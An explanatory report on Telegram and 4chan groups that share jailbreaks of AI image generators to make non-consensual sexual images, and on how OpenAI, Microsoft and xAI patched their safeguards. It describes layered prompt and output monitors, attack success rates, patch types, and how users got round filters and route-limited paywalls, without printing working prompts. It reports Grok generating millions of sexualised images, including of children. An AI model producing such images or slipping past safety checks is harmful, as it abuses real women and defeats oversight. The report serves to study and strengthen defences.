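# Groups that share jailbreaks of AI image generators, and the limits of patching

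## Image generators, their safeguards and what a patch changes

An AI image generator turns a written description into a picture, or alters a photograph that a user supplies. Most people use one through a chatbot or a phone app, while the model runs on a company's servers. The large providers forbid sexual images of real people made without their consent. Researchers call these images non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), a term that also covers real photographs shared against the subject's will.

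Some users try to get the forbidden pictures anyway. A safeguard is any measure that stops a generator from producing them, and a jailbreak is an input that gets past the safeguards. People who find jailbreaks often pass them on, and some gather in exploit groups, which are online groups whose members find, share and improve jailbreaks. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, describe a precursor, a 2017 Reddit forum whose more than 90,000 subscribers put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. Reddit banned the forum in February 2018, and many members moved to a site of their own. Exploit groups drew wide attention in early 2024 because of Microsoft's Designer tool. More recently, people who misuse Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, have used chats on the messaging app Telegram.

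Ding and colleagues compare efforts against NCII to whack-a-mole, because when one image, model or app disappears, another soon takes its place. Many people conclude that the groups work faster than companies can fix their generators. Testing that conclusion requires knowing what a company can change and how quickly.

### One request, step by step

A hosted generator is an image model that runs on a company's servers, so every request passes through machinery that the company can inspect and alter at any time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes that machinery in some detail. (A system card is a developer's public account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards.)

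If a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a sexualised version, a language model checks the request against OpenAI's rules before anything reaches the image model. The service refuses requests that break the rules. In the earlier design described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the chatbot made this check itself and could decline to start the image tool. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) explains that the company also trained the model's "thinking" mode to respond to a forbidden request at this stage with a harmless picture instead of the one requested.

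A request that passes the first check goes to a monitor, a second model that can read both text and images. The monitor examines the uploaded photograph together with the instruction, because an ordinary portrait and a mild sentence can combine to request a forbidden edit. The image model generates a picture only after this check. The monitor then checks the finished picture, and OpenAI withholds it if it breaks the rules.

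The last layer of safeguards applies to the user's account. In 2025 OpenAI said that it bans users whose uploads match known child sexual abuse material and reports them to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI mentions suspending accounts for repeated misuse only in the passage on biological risks. On other subjects, it says only that it has widened its monitoring and enforcement. It is therefore unclear how quickly someone who spends an evening testing jailbreaks for sexual images would lose access, even though the company can see the whole series of attempts.

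Google's list of protections looks similar but puts more weight on training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists filtering of the training data, further training on feedback from people and automated critics, and safety filters in the finished product. It gives no failure rates for any of them.

### How much the checks catch

For the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts that its staff had designed to provoke forbidden images. In the ordinary mode, the model produced a forbidden picture for 685 of them, or 22 percent. The check on images caught 598 of those pictures and the check on prompts caught 529, with many caught by both. Together they caught 658, leaving 27 that a user would have seen.

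If the two checks failed independently, about 20 pictures would have gotten past both. The actual number was 27, which hints that a request that gets past one check is somewhat more likely to get past the other, but that is too few cases to conclude much.

The thinking mode produced forbidden pictures only 6.7 percent of the time. But the checks caught 87.5 percent of those pictures, compared with 96.1 percent in the ordinary mode, probably because training had removed the easy cases and left the hard ones. In both modes, a forbidden picture got through on slightly under one attempt in a hundred. Better training of the model and better checks around it partly substitute for each other, so their gains do not simply add up.

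In OpenAI's test for the next release, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the forbidden output) was 1.09 percent for one version of Images 2.5 and 1.64 percent for Images 2.0. For sexual prompts, the rates were 0.52 percent and 2.07 percent. OpenAI notes that none of the differences on this measure is statistically significant, which includes the fourfold difference for sexual prompts. Those two rates would fit a test of as few as 193 prompts, with one failure for the new model and four for the old.

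A lone user with one idea has little chance of success at a rate of half a percent, but a group can make many attempts. If 100 different attempts each had an independent 0.52 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.9948¹⁰⁰, or about 41 percent. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration. A more serious problem is that a test counts each prompt once, whereas an exploit group discards the failures and copies the success. A low average can therefore hide a single jailbreak that works nearly every time for everyone who has it. OpenAI itself limits its findings to "a fixed adversarial test set".

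### The kinds of patch

A patch is a change to a deployed system that stops a known jailbreak or a family of them. OpenAI and Google give no deployment times in their 2026 cards, so the speeds below are inferred from the work each change requires.

| Patch | Speed | What it covers | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked term | Very fast; an edit to a list | The listed wording | Anyone with an innocent use for the term |
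| Rewritten policy for a monitor | Fast; new text and some testing, no training | Whatever the monitor can recognise under the new rule | Wrong refusals near the line; slower service |
| Retrained classifier | Slower; needs labelled examples and training | Requests or images that resemble the examples | Wrong refusals, spread over all users |
| Retrained model | Slowest; often months | Potentially a whole family of jailbreaks | Changed behaviour, sometimes on unrelated requests |
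| Withdrawn feature | Fast; a product decision | Everything that depends on the feature, where the company has removed it | Every legitimate user of the feature |
| Banned account | Fast once the company has identified the user | One user; the jailbreak still works for others | Few people, but a total loss for anyone banned by mistake |

A classifier is a model that sorts content into categories such as allowed and forbidden. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way of building one, in which staff collect thousands of labelled examples and the classifier infers the rules from them. Because the classifier is never given the rules themselves, changing a rule means retraining it. OpenAI therefore built a monitor, Safety Reasoner, that takes the written policy as input each time it classifies content, and the company uses it on the output of its image generators.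 Staff can revise the policy in less time than retraining would take, which matters a good deal when developers are racing against groups that share jailbreaks.

That flexibility requires more computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16 percent of total computing power in some launches. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can also be more accurate than the public version of the tool, so a company may want to use the rewritten policy immediately and a retrained classifier later.

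The main model changes most slowly. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of jailbreaks of text chatbots from 2023, explains that retraining a leading language model is so expensive that its built-in refusals often lag behind the newest jailbreaks by months or more. A company can update a separate detector far more often, and the researchers retrained one every week in their experiment. Their evidence concerns text, but image services also combine a costly model with cheaper checks around it.

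The crudest patch is to remove a feature, and companies sometimes withhold one from the start. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it did not let users edit uploaded photographs of children, and it refused requests for the style of a living artist. OpenAI had tried to stop its older DALL·E models from depicting any public figure. In 2025 it replaced that rule with narrower ones for adult public figures, partly to allow satire and political speech. When a company loosens a safeguard in this way, a group may be able to make images that were previously blocked without finding a new jailbreak.

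A company that withdraws a feature may also leave other routes to it open. On 9 January 2026 the social network X limited its Grok chatbot's image generation to paying subscribers, but Ding and colleagues report that journalists found free users could still reach the same model by other routes, including Grok's own website and app.

Stricter checks can block more unsafe images, but they can also refuse more requests that the rules allow. OpenAI's 2025 figures give a rough measure of this tradeoff. OpenAI compared its prompt and output checks alone with the same checks plus refusals by the chat model. On prompts from outside testers whom it had asked to attack the system, adding the refusals cut unsafe results from 4.5 to 2.9 percent but raised wrong refusals of allowed requests from 5.9 to 14.4 percent. On prompts meant to reflect real-world use, both changes were much smaller. Unsafe results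 fell from 7.1 to 6.8 percent, and wrong refusals rose from 0.4 to 0.7 percent.

*OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* (2026) gives OpenAI's own count of more than 3 billion images a week. At that volume, even a patch that wrongly blocked only one harmless request in a thousand would stop users from making roughly 3 million images a week.

The problem is worse when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose one request in a thousand is forbidden, and a filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests and wrongly allows 1 percent of forbidden ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 990 forbidden ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about ten of every eleven blocked requests would be harmless. A company therefore has good reason to test a patch before deploying it, but the jailbreak still works during testing.

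### Models that nobody can patch

All of this assumes that the company runs the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produced. They can then make pictures on a private computer with no prompt check, no monitoring and no account to lose. The maker can publish a safer version later but cannot recall the old copies. Refusals trained into the weights are not secure either, because anyone with a copy can train it further.

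Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 "deepfake" variants of open-weight models, most of them sexual, on platforms where developers share models. One platform banned models of real people in April 2025. Journalists then found that users had reuploaded more than 5,000 of them elsewhere. This is displacement, a move to another method, tool or platform after one closes.

Hosted generators still attract exploit groups because they give realistic results to people without technical skill or a powerful computer. Nudifying services, which are websites, apps or chat bots that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, sell the same convenience. Ding and colleagues note that these services do not disclose which model they run on. Perfect patches on every hosted generator would leave those routes open, but would change how much skill, money and effort the pictures take and how many people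 bother to make them.

### What Telegram offers a group

Telegram claims more than a billion active users. Its groups hold up to 200,000 people, all of whom can post unless an administrator restricts them. Its channels broadcast one way, from the owner to an unlimited number of subscribers. People who share exploits can use a group to test them and a channel to announce which ones work. Members can search old messages and divide a large group into topics, so newcomers can use the chat history somewhat like a manual. Administrators can pin a message at the top of the chat and keep editing it, and Telegram suggests using it for an up-to-date list of links to other groups and channels.

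Bots, small programs that operate inside Telegram, can connect a chat to outside services and take payments. A nudifying service can therefore be one tap away from the group that recommends it. Telegram's *Star subscriptions* describes invitation links that admit people to a channel for a monthly payment in Stars, the app's own currency. Its *Super Channels, Star Reactions and Subscriptions* announces that bots can also offer paid pictures and videos.

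A chat group differs from a public forum mostly in who can read it. Piet and colleagues could reconstruct which text jailbreaks were popular in 2023 partly because a public website had listed them with users' votes and the Internet Archive had kept copies. Staff at any AI company could have read the same pages. A public Telegram group is nearly as open, since anyone can view its entire history. A private one does not appear in search, and Marjanov, Tsuchiya and colleagues explain in *Stayin' Alive* that a newcomer needs an invitation link that typically expires soon. Anyone who gets in can usually read everything members have posted and not deleted.

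Outsiders also have less leverage over private groups. Telegram states in its answer on copyright complaints that it does not process requests about private groups and chats, though it reviews reports of illegal public content. The company has become less hands-off. In September 2024 it announced that it would give certain user data to law enforcement, and Marjanov and colleagues date the first reports of more frequent channel bans to January 2025.

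Outsiders can also get into private Telegram channels. The same researchers, who studied markets for stolen data, got into more than 1,500 channels, 30 percent of them private. They counted 155 "gateway" channels, which exist mainly to point members to other channels, and found owners who prepared a backup before the main channel disappeared. Trading stolen card numbers is different from sharing image jailbreaks, so these findings are evidence of what Telegram makes possible, but they don't prove that jailbreak groups are as well organised.

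### Five delays and the window of exposure

The race between a group and a company consists of five delays. Somebody has to find a jailbreak, and it has to spread. The company has to notice it, then build, test and deploy a patch. After that, the group has to find a replacement.

The window of exposure is the time between the finder sharing a jailbreak with a group and a patch taking effect. Its length depends on how long the company takes to notice the jailbreak and deploy the patch. If the jailbreak spreads widely, more people use it during the window, but the company may also patch it sooner, because thousands of similar requests are easier to notice than a handful. A method may therefore last longer in a small paid channel than in a public group of 100,000, though far fewer people would use it.

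A company can take weeks to learn of a flaw even when the finder means to help. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) records that the security firm found a flaw in ChatGPT's image safeguards on 1 January 2026 and reported it to OpenAI on 28 January. During those 27 days, OpenAI would have had to discover the flaw on its own. Members of an exploit group don't intend to report what they find, so the company depends on its monitoring, reporters, or someone inside the group.

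After a patch blocks a group's jailbreak, the group has none that works until it finds another. If a member has kept one in reserve, the interruption lasts only as long as it takes to send a message. How much of the time a group can get what it wants depends on the length of these interruptions relative to the periods when a jailbreak works.

People use "faster than patches" to make at least two different claims about these delays. The weaker claim is that pictures get out before the company patches the jailbreak. This is almost always true, since companies patch jailbreaks they already know about, and it is little evidence of who is winning. The stronger claim is that groups replace a lost jailbreak more quickly than companies notice and close the next one. This could be true when companies block terms but false when they retrain models. A company can improve its position by acting sooner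 or by choosing a broader patch that makes the next jailbreak harder to find, even if that patch takes longer to deploy.

Outsiders rarely see all five delays. A company may announce the date of a fix without saying when it learned of the problem, and the first post about a jailbreak may be in a private chat. When a reporter finds that a generator still produces forbidden images a day after an announced fix, the group may have got around the patch with a new jailbreak found overnight, or the old jailbreak may still work because the company patched one interface and left another open.

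## What reporters saw inside the groups

In late January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. Reporters traced them to people who traded jailbreaks for Designer, a free Microsoft image generator that ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3 model. The tools are out of date, but the case is still useful because reporters recorded when a group had the images, when Microsoft changed Designer, and what users wrote to one another afterwards.

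### The contests on 4chan

The Taylor Swift deepfakes came out of a contest on the anonymous message board 4chan. For weeks, users had competed daily to find wordings that would defeat the filters of popular image generators. They wanted sexual images of famous women, including singers and politicians. The network analysis firm Graphika discovered the contests, and Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) made them public on 5 February. According to Graphika, the Swift images first appeared on 4chan in early January, then moved to Telegram and finally to X.

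CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports that Graphika found a thread urging users to get around the safeguards of DALL·E and Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, as well as Designer.

Months earlier, 4chan users had shared a guide to misusing Bing Image Creator. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) reports that the guide spread on the site in the first days after Microsoft moved the tool to DALL·E 3. Between 1 October and the article's publication on 6 October, 254 posts on a single 4chan board mentioned the tool's address. Many of those posts may have been idle talk, and Bellingcat's examples are political propaganda, not nudes.

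### From Telegram to X

The images spread widely on X on Wednesday 24 January. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* cites The Verge's figures for one of the most prominent posts, which drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in about 17 hours before X suspended the account. Other accounts reposted the images, new fakes followed, and X blocked searches for Swift's name for a few days. No change to Designer could have recalled those pictures, and the reach of a picture that has already been posted depends on how fast the social network acts.

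Emanuel Maiberg and Samantha Cole of the technology news site 404 Media had seen exactly the same images a day before they flooded X, in a Telegram group devoted to abusive images of women. Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole* cites 404 Media's finding that members recommended Designer to one another and often shared prompts that got past its safeguards.

SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft and X respond to Taylor Swift AI misuse* (2024) objected on 29 January that the Telegram story came only from 404 Media and that other outlets had repeated it without confirming it. Estimates of the group's size ranged from thousands to tens of thousands of users. SiliconANGLE also looked on 4chan for people taking credit for the images and found none. A week later, a second team, at Graphika, placed the images on both 4chan and Telegram before they reached X. That answers much of the objection,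 but the group's size is still uncertain.

The link to Designer is less certain. DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes* reports that Microsoft said its investigation could not confirm that Designer had produced the images on X. OpenAI told CBS News that the images did not come from ChatGPT or OpenAI's API, which leaves Microsoft's own products as a possible source. Members of the Telegram group recommended Designer, the 4chan thread contained instructions for it, and 404 Media's reporters used it to generate suggestive pictures of a celebrity. This is good evidence that the groups had a working jailbreak for Designer, but weaker evidence that they used it to make the images on X.

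### Microsoft's changes and what users wrote about them

Platformer reported that Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within a few hours of the story breaking. On Friday 26 January, a spokesperson told 404 Media that the company was investigating and taking "appropriate action", and warned that people who repeatedly tried to make forbidden content could lose access. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* then described added protections in Designer, including stronger filtering of text prompts. Columbia Journalism Review dates these protections to Monday 29 January. Microsoft later told VentureBeat that it had strengthened its existing safety systems and was still investigating.

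The earlier methods failed when 404 Media's reporters tried them again. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes a user who wrote "It's toast now" and complained that requests for several celebrities returned only generic women. The patch had therefore stopped the jailbreaks people were using. But the complaint was about losing the celebrities' likenesses, so Designer may still have produced sexual pictures of invented women, which Microsoft's rules also forbade but which would not count as NCII.

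Neowin, citing 404 Media, reported that the Telegram channels were still active and that their members were looking for ways to exploit other AI services. Users on 4chan claimed they had already found new ways past Microsoft's blocks on Designer and Bing.

If they were right, replacements were available within about five days of the first keyword blocks. But no outsider tested the new methods, and a user might claim success after one lucky picture. The players may also have had these methods before the patch, since weeks of daily contests would have left them with many wordings to try. Bloomberg reports that people were still asking for Swift deepfakes on 30 January, which is evidence of demand but doesn't show that anyone could meet it.

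The lifespan of the original jailbreaks is just as hard to determine. If users made the Swift images with Designer in early January, they had some working method for about three weeks before the patch. But they were looking for new wordings every day, so perhaps no single jailbreak worked for that whole time. Microsoft gave no firm date for the changes. Reporters learned of the patch from their own tests and from users' complaints, so they could date it only roughly.

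Critics cited by VentureBeat, including Neil Turkewitz, a former music industry executive, argued that Microsoft had aimed its patch at deepfakes of celebrities and might have left less famous people exposed. A filter that looks for famous names in prompts won't catch a request for pictures of a colleague, and users of later generators that accept photographs don't need to give a name at all.

### The warnings from inside Microsoft

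Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, reported a flaw in DALL·E 3 nearly two months before the Swift images spread. In early December 2023, while testing the model on his own initiative, he found a way past some of its safeguards that let him make violent and disturbing images. His letters, collected in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), and the correspondence he gave to GeekWire provide a fairly exact chronology.

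Jones told his managers on 1 December and, on their instructions, filed a report with Microsoft's internal security system. The security staff closed the case that day because it did not seem to threaten Microsoft's network or user accounts, and suggested he write to OpenAI. He wrote on 9 December and received no reply. On 14 December he published an open letter asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL·E 3, and said in it that the flaw was still there that morning. His manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the letter taken down, and he deleted it.

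After Jones wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general on 30 January, Microsoft and OpenAI told GeekWire that they had investigated and that his technique did not bypass their safety filters. The companies did not publish their tests and Jones did not publish his technique, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. There is also no evidence that the groups used his technique. Jones himself presented the Swift images as an example of the kind of abuse he had feared.

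According to Jones, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI took in concerns through an email address that forwarded to five employees. He received no tracking number and knew of no deadline for an answer. A senior leader on Copilot Designer, a Microsoft image tool that also used DALL·E 3, told him that the office did not pass reports about the tool to the product team. Whether or not Jones was right about the flaw, a company with that arrangement could hold a precise account of a jailbreak for weeks without the people who write the filters seeing it.

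Jones kept testing. On 14 February 2024 he complained in an internal post, which drew more than 70,000 views, that Copilot Designer still made realistic pictures of teenagers with assault rifles even though he had reported the problem before. He also found that it sometimes added sexualised women to pictures without being asked, a tendency OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023. These images required no jailbreak, so a company could not prevent them by blocking the groups' latest wordings.

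On 6 March Jones sent letters to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and gave the board an archive of more than 200 images. Two days later The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), citing CNBC, reported that Copilot Designer now refused several of the prompts in his complaints, including the one for armed teenagers, and warned users that repeated violations would get them blocked. The tool still produced violent car crash scenes and copyrighted Disney characters.

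A complaint that had gone unanswered inside Microsoft for at least three weeks led to a change within about two days of becoming public. Microsoft may already have been preparing the change, and its spokesperson told CNBC that it adjusts its filters continually. But in the Swift case, too, the response came quickly after press coverage. According to The Decoder, the artist Josh McDuffie, who demonstrated a way past Copilot Designer's safeguards in late December 2023, had also been reporting the problem for weeks without a reply.

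Reporters did not record how the Telegram group or the 4chan players reacted to the March restrictions. Those restrictions mostly covered violence, drugs and politics, so people who wanted celebrity nudes may hardly have noticed them.

Jones contrasted Microsoft's approach with Google's. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in February 2024, after it had produced offensive images. Jones had asked Microsoft for a similar withdrawal, but Microsoft did not make one.

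### Two years in one Telegram community

Maiberg kept following these groups after the Swift story. In January 2026, when X users were openly asking Grok to undress women in photographs, he wrote that he had followed one Telegram community "for a couple of years now". Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes his report and describes a group whose members find workarounds for AI products' safeguards and use them mostly to harass, abuse and bully women.

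Maiberg concluded from what he had read there that sexual images of real people, including minors, are "the cost of doing business with AI image generators". Based on the exploits he saw on Telegram, he expected the problem with Grok to get much worse before it improved. He added that some companies prevent this abuse better than others. This is in tension with the idea of a fixed cost, because it suggests that a company's choices affect how many of these images the groups can get.

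He took a similar view earlier, in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog*. Writing during the Swift affair, he argued that abuse would continue until AI companies took safeguards more seriously, voluntarily or under pressure, and that their leaders give in to public scrutiny. His main complaint was that companies do too little, and he did not argue that patches cannot work.

Pixel Envy objects to the phrase "cost of doing business" because it treats the abuse as unavoidable. It argues that product design matters, because a generator with an open text box lets people experiment until they find a weak point, while an editing tool that can only remove objects from a photograph gives them much less to experiment with. The objection is valid but limited, since the text box is also what most customers want from an image generator.

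The main finding from Maiberg's two years of watching the community is that it lasted while companies replaced their models and added safeguards. But a reporter can follow a group for that long only if it stays active. Groups that fell apart after a patch, or whose members lost interest, would produce no story. Maiberg's experience is therefore good evidence that such a community can survive, but it is little help in estimating how many do. The community's survival also doesn't mean that its jailbreaks always worked. Members may have spent weeks at a time without one that did, talking and sharing old pictures.

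### Asking, testing and swapping

Metro, a British newspaper, looked more closely at daily life in a Telegram group where members used Grok. International Business Times UK's *Disturbing Telegram Groups Exposed* retells Metro's January 2026 investigation. Metro did not name the group, so it could be part of the community that Maiberg follows, and the two accounts may not be independent.

One member posted a short video that he called his most successful yet. He had made it from a photograph of his wife's friend taken at a social event. Others pressed him for the exact prompt so they could do the same to their wives, relatives or strangers. Many members named Grok Imagine, an xAI service that turns text or photographs into short videos with sound. They reported that it would remove clothing or change a woman's pose after some trial and error.

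Members also posted pictures from women's personal accounts and asked the group to sexualise them, and some replied with a series of results. A few offered to trade prompts or finished files. A man who gets someone else to make the picture doesn't need to learn a jailbreak, so one skilled member with a working method can supply many others. A patch that stops most members may therefore reduce the number of pictures by a much smaller proportion.

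The talk of trial and error means that some attempts failed, but nobody counted them. A member who succeeded on his second attempt would post the same clip as one who succeeded on his fiftieth. Some who never succeeded probably posted nothing, or only asked for help. A group's messages therefore make a generator seem easier to jailbreak than it is. To work out an attack success rate, a reporter would need records of every attempt, including those that members never mentioned, and only the company has those records.

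It is also unclear how much jailbreaking Grok required. xAI offered a "spicy" mode for more provocative material but kept some protections against fully nude images of real people. Some of the group's pictures may have required a jailbreak, and others only a request that a stricter company would have refused. The Metro report is therefore better evidence of how members cooperate than of how well they can get around strong safeguards.

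Members of the group that Metro watched also used or discussed software other than Grok, much as the Telegram users of 2024 had looked beyond Designer. The Decoder reports that the research group AI Forensics also saw Telegram users share prompts for commercial chatbots, including Grok and Google's Gemini. According to Indicator's *Grok's mass undressing event isn't an aberration. It's the new normal*, Wired found people using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make sexualised images without consent.

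The reports from 2024 and 2026 describe the same routine. Someone posts a result, and others ask for the prompt, try it on their own targets and report back. If the method stops working, members complain, look for a new wording or switch to another service. Most members need little technical skill because they can copy what worked for others. The groups may rely on a few persistent members to find new jailbreaks, but the reporters did not measure who found what.

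### Why members keep going

The 4chan users were making sexual and violent images of real women, and they enjoyed beating the filters meant to stop them. Cristina López G., the Graphika analyst who studied them, told Bloomberg that "the 'challenge' of circumventing the safeguards" drove the community and that its members treated new restrictions as one more obstacle to defeat. For people with this motive, a patch prompts new attempts. Swift was not their most frequent target, which fits the idea that the puzzle mattered to them at least as much as the person in the picture.

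Members also wanted an audience. Gizmodo, citing 404 Media, reports that people in the Telegram group joked and celebrated when the Swift images went viral. In the group Metro described, others immediately asked the man who boasted of his best clip how he had made it. Members who share prompts and finished pictures there get attention and requests.

The men in Metro's account also targeted people they knew: wives, friends and relatives. One described himself as addicted to making fake sexual images of his wife. Another posted photographs of his partner and urged the group to degrade her. A man with a particular victim in mind has little reason to care which company's model he uses, and if Grok refuses, he can try another.

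People with these different motives probably react differently to a patch. Those who like the challenge have a reason to keep attacking the same product, while those who want a picture of a particular woman have a reason to move to an easier one. The little that reporters saw in late January 2024 fits this, as the 4chan players claimed to have found new ways past the safeguards on Designer and Bing while the Telegram users looked at other services. This is only a hint, because it is a single observation over a few days and most members probably have mixed motives.

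Some members understood that attention brings patches. In 2024, people in the Telegram group joked that the publicity around the Swift images might get the group shut down. During the Grok affair in January 2026, one user complained that too many people were making such requests openly under women's posts on X and would ruin the method for everyone. "Should be done in private groups," the user wrote, according to Indicator. X imposed its limit on free users after about two weeks of public outrage, but the group Metro reported on had been using the same tool before the outrage began.

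## Grok in 2026: what still worked after each announced fix

Reporters followed Microsoft's 2024 fixes for only a few days, but they tested Grok repeatedly through 2026. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada later obtained the dates of many Grok fixes from the companies that made them. The dates appear in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of an investigation under Canada's privacy law.

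People can reach Grok by tagging its account on X, using the chatbot inside X, or using the separate Grok app and website. The tagged account posts the finished picture publicly in the same thread, while pictures from the other two routes stay private unless the user shares a link. The companies can restrict each route separately, so a test's result often depends on which route the tester used.

In July 2025 xAI installed a new image model, Grok Imagine, on all three routes. It preserved a person's face during an edit better than the previous model. By early August it had a "spicy" mode, and *From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025) described intense criticism of the explicit celebrity clips the mode produced. RAINN's *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse* quotes Jess Weatherbed, a reporter for The Verge, who got topless videos of Taylor Swift on her first try without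 asking for nudity.

On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI added an editing button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), users had increasingly been asking Grok's public account to undress people that month. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine.

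### Three million images in eleven days

The most widely quoted estimate of the damage comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, which took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised. Applying that share to a total of about 4.6 million images gives an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests a total of about 23,000.

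The sampling error is small. For a random sample of this size, the 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, which is roughly 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is based on far fewer cases and ranges from about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither margin accounts for misclassified images.

CCDH's definition of a sexualised image matters more to its estimate of three million than the sampling error does. It covered any image of a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, whether or not the person was real or had objected. Many of the three million images are therefore NCII, but some are probably pictures of invented people or of users themselves.

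Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) analysed 525,000 images from the first week of January for *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* in The New York Times. One AI model picked out images containing women, another judged whether they were sexual, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41 percent of Grok's images were sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days.

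*Grok Unleashed*, an earlier report for AI Forensics (Bouchaud, 2026), examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. Of these, 53 percent showed people in minimal attire, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives 43 percent, close to the newspaper's figure, though the samples and methods differed. CCDH's share is higher partly because it also counted men and children.

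An early estimate by Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection, was far lower than CCDH's. Indicator reports that Copyleaks found roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* calculates that CCDH's total works out at 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks called its figure conservative, and it counted only nonconsensual images, on the day the surge began.

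X Corp., the company that runs X, told the Canadian regulator that it started its crisis protocol on 28 December. xAI introduced its first technical restrictions on 8 January. CCDH's sample covers almost exactly the days in between, so most of those images date from after the companies knew about the problem. X Corp. had written in its privacy assessment that the incident showed that its response protocol was effective, but the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called the response insufficient and untimely.

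The companies also told the regulator that "adversarial users" had circumvented their safeguards. But AI Forensics, which had collected 50,000 requests as well as the images, found that simple, direct requests were enough. Most of the surge needed no jailbreak, although some users resorted to indirect wording.

### A paywall on one route

The paywall took effect on 8 January, or 9 January in most press reports, and covered only Grok's public account. Free users could still get around it through the separate app, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). They could also open the editing tool through ordinary controls elsewhere in X, on both computers and phones. Tech Brew (2026) reported that The Verge had found those controls by 9 January.

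404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* described the paywall as "pretty leaky" and noted that people who paid $8 a month could still get such images from the public account, where everyone could see them. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who called the measure "insulting" and "not effective".

Users got past this paywall within hours without having to invent anything, because X had closed one route and left others open.

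Even so, the paywall probably prevented a lot of images. AI Forensics found that verified users accounted for 22 percent of the public account's images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the number of images would have fallen by 78 percent. Conger and colleagues also report a significant fall.

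xAI says that it made a second change on the same day. It told the Canadian regulator that from 8 January the public account no longer answered requests for sexualised images of identifiable people. 404 Media's report on paying subscribers is hard to reconcile with a complete block. Some such restriction must have taken effect within days, though, because AI Forensics found that the share of images with people in minimal attire dropped from about half to under 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. X had barely announced its next set of limits by then. The paywall could explain so large a fall in the share only if subscribers wanted very different pictures from everyone else.

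### The January limits on editing real people

On 14 January, X announced three measures (Agarwal, 2026, *Musk's xAI limits Grok's ability to create images on X after backlash*). Grok's public account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Only subscribers would be able to create or edit any images through that account. X would also block users from generating images of real people in underwear, swimwear and similar clothing wherever such images are illegal.

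*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes X's statement that the geographical block covered the public account and the chatbot inside X. The statement left out the separate app and website. Conger and colleagues report that users could still make sexual content there in private. xAI later gave the Canadian regulator a different account, saying it had also extended its restrictions to the app and website on 14 January.

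Musk was confident about the safeguards. Forbes India's *X restricts Grok after explicit deepfake allegations* quotes him as saying that "adversarial hacking" might sometimes produce something unexpected and that "we fix the bug immediately". The Hans India's *X Curbs Grok’s Bikini Edits on Real People* reports that he also challenged X's users to break Grok's image moderation after an account closely linked to him said that all its attempts had failed. Nobody counted the attempts that followed, so their success rate is unknown.

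Reports from the next morning conflict. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, cites reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on 15 January, and that the new limits did not cover the assistant inside X. TechSpot found that Grok now refused such requests in Britain. Both accounts could be right if X introduced the block in stages or if the testers accessed Grok in different ways.

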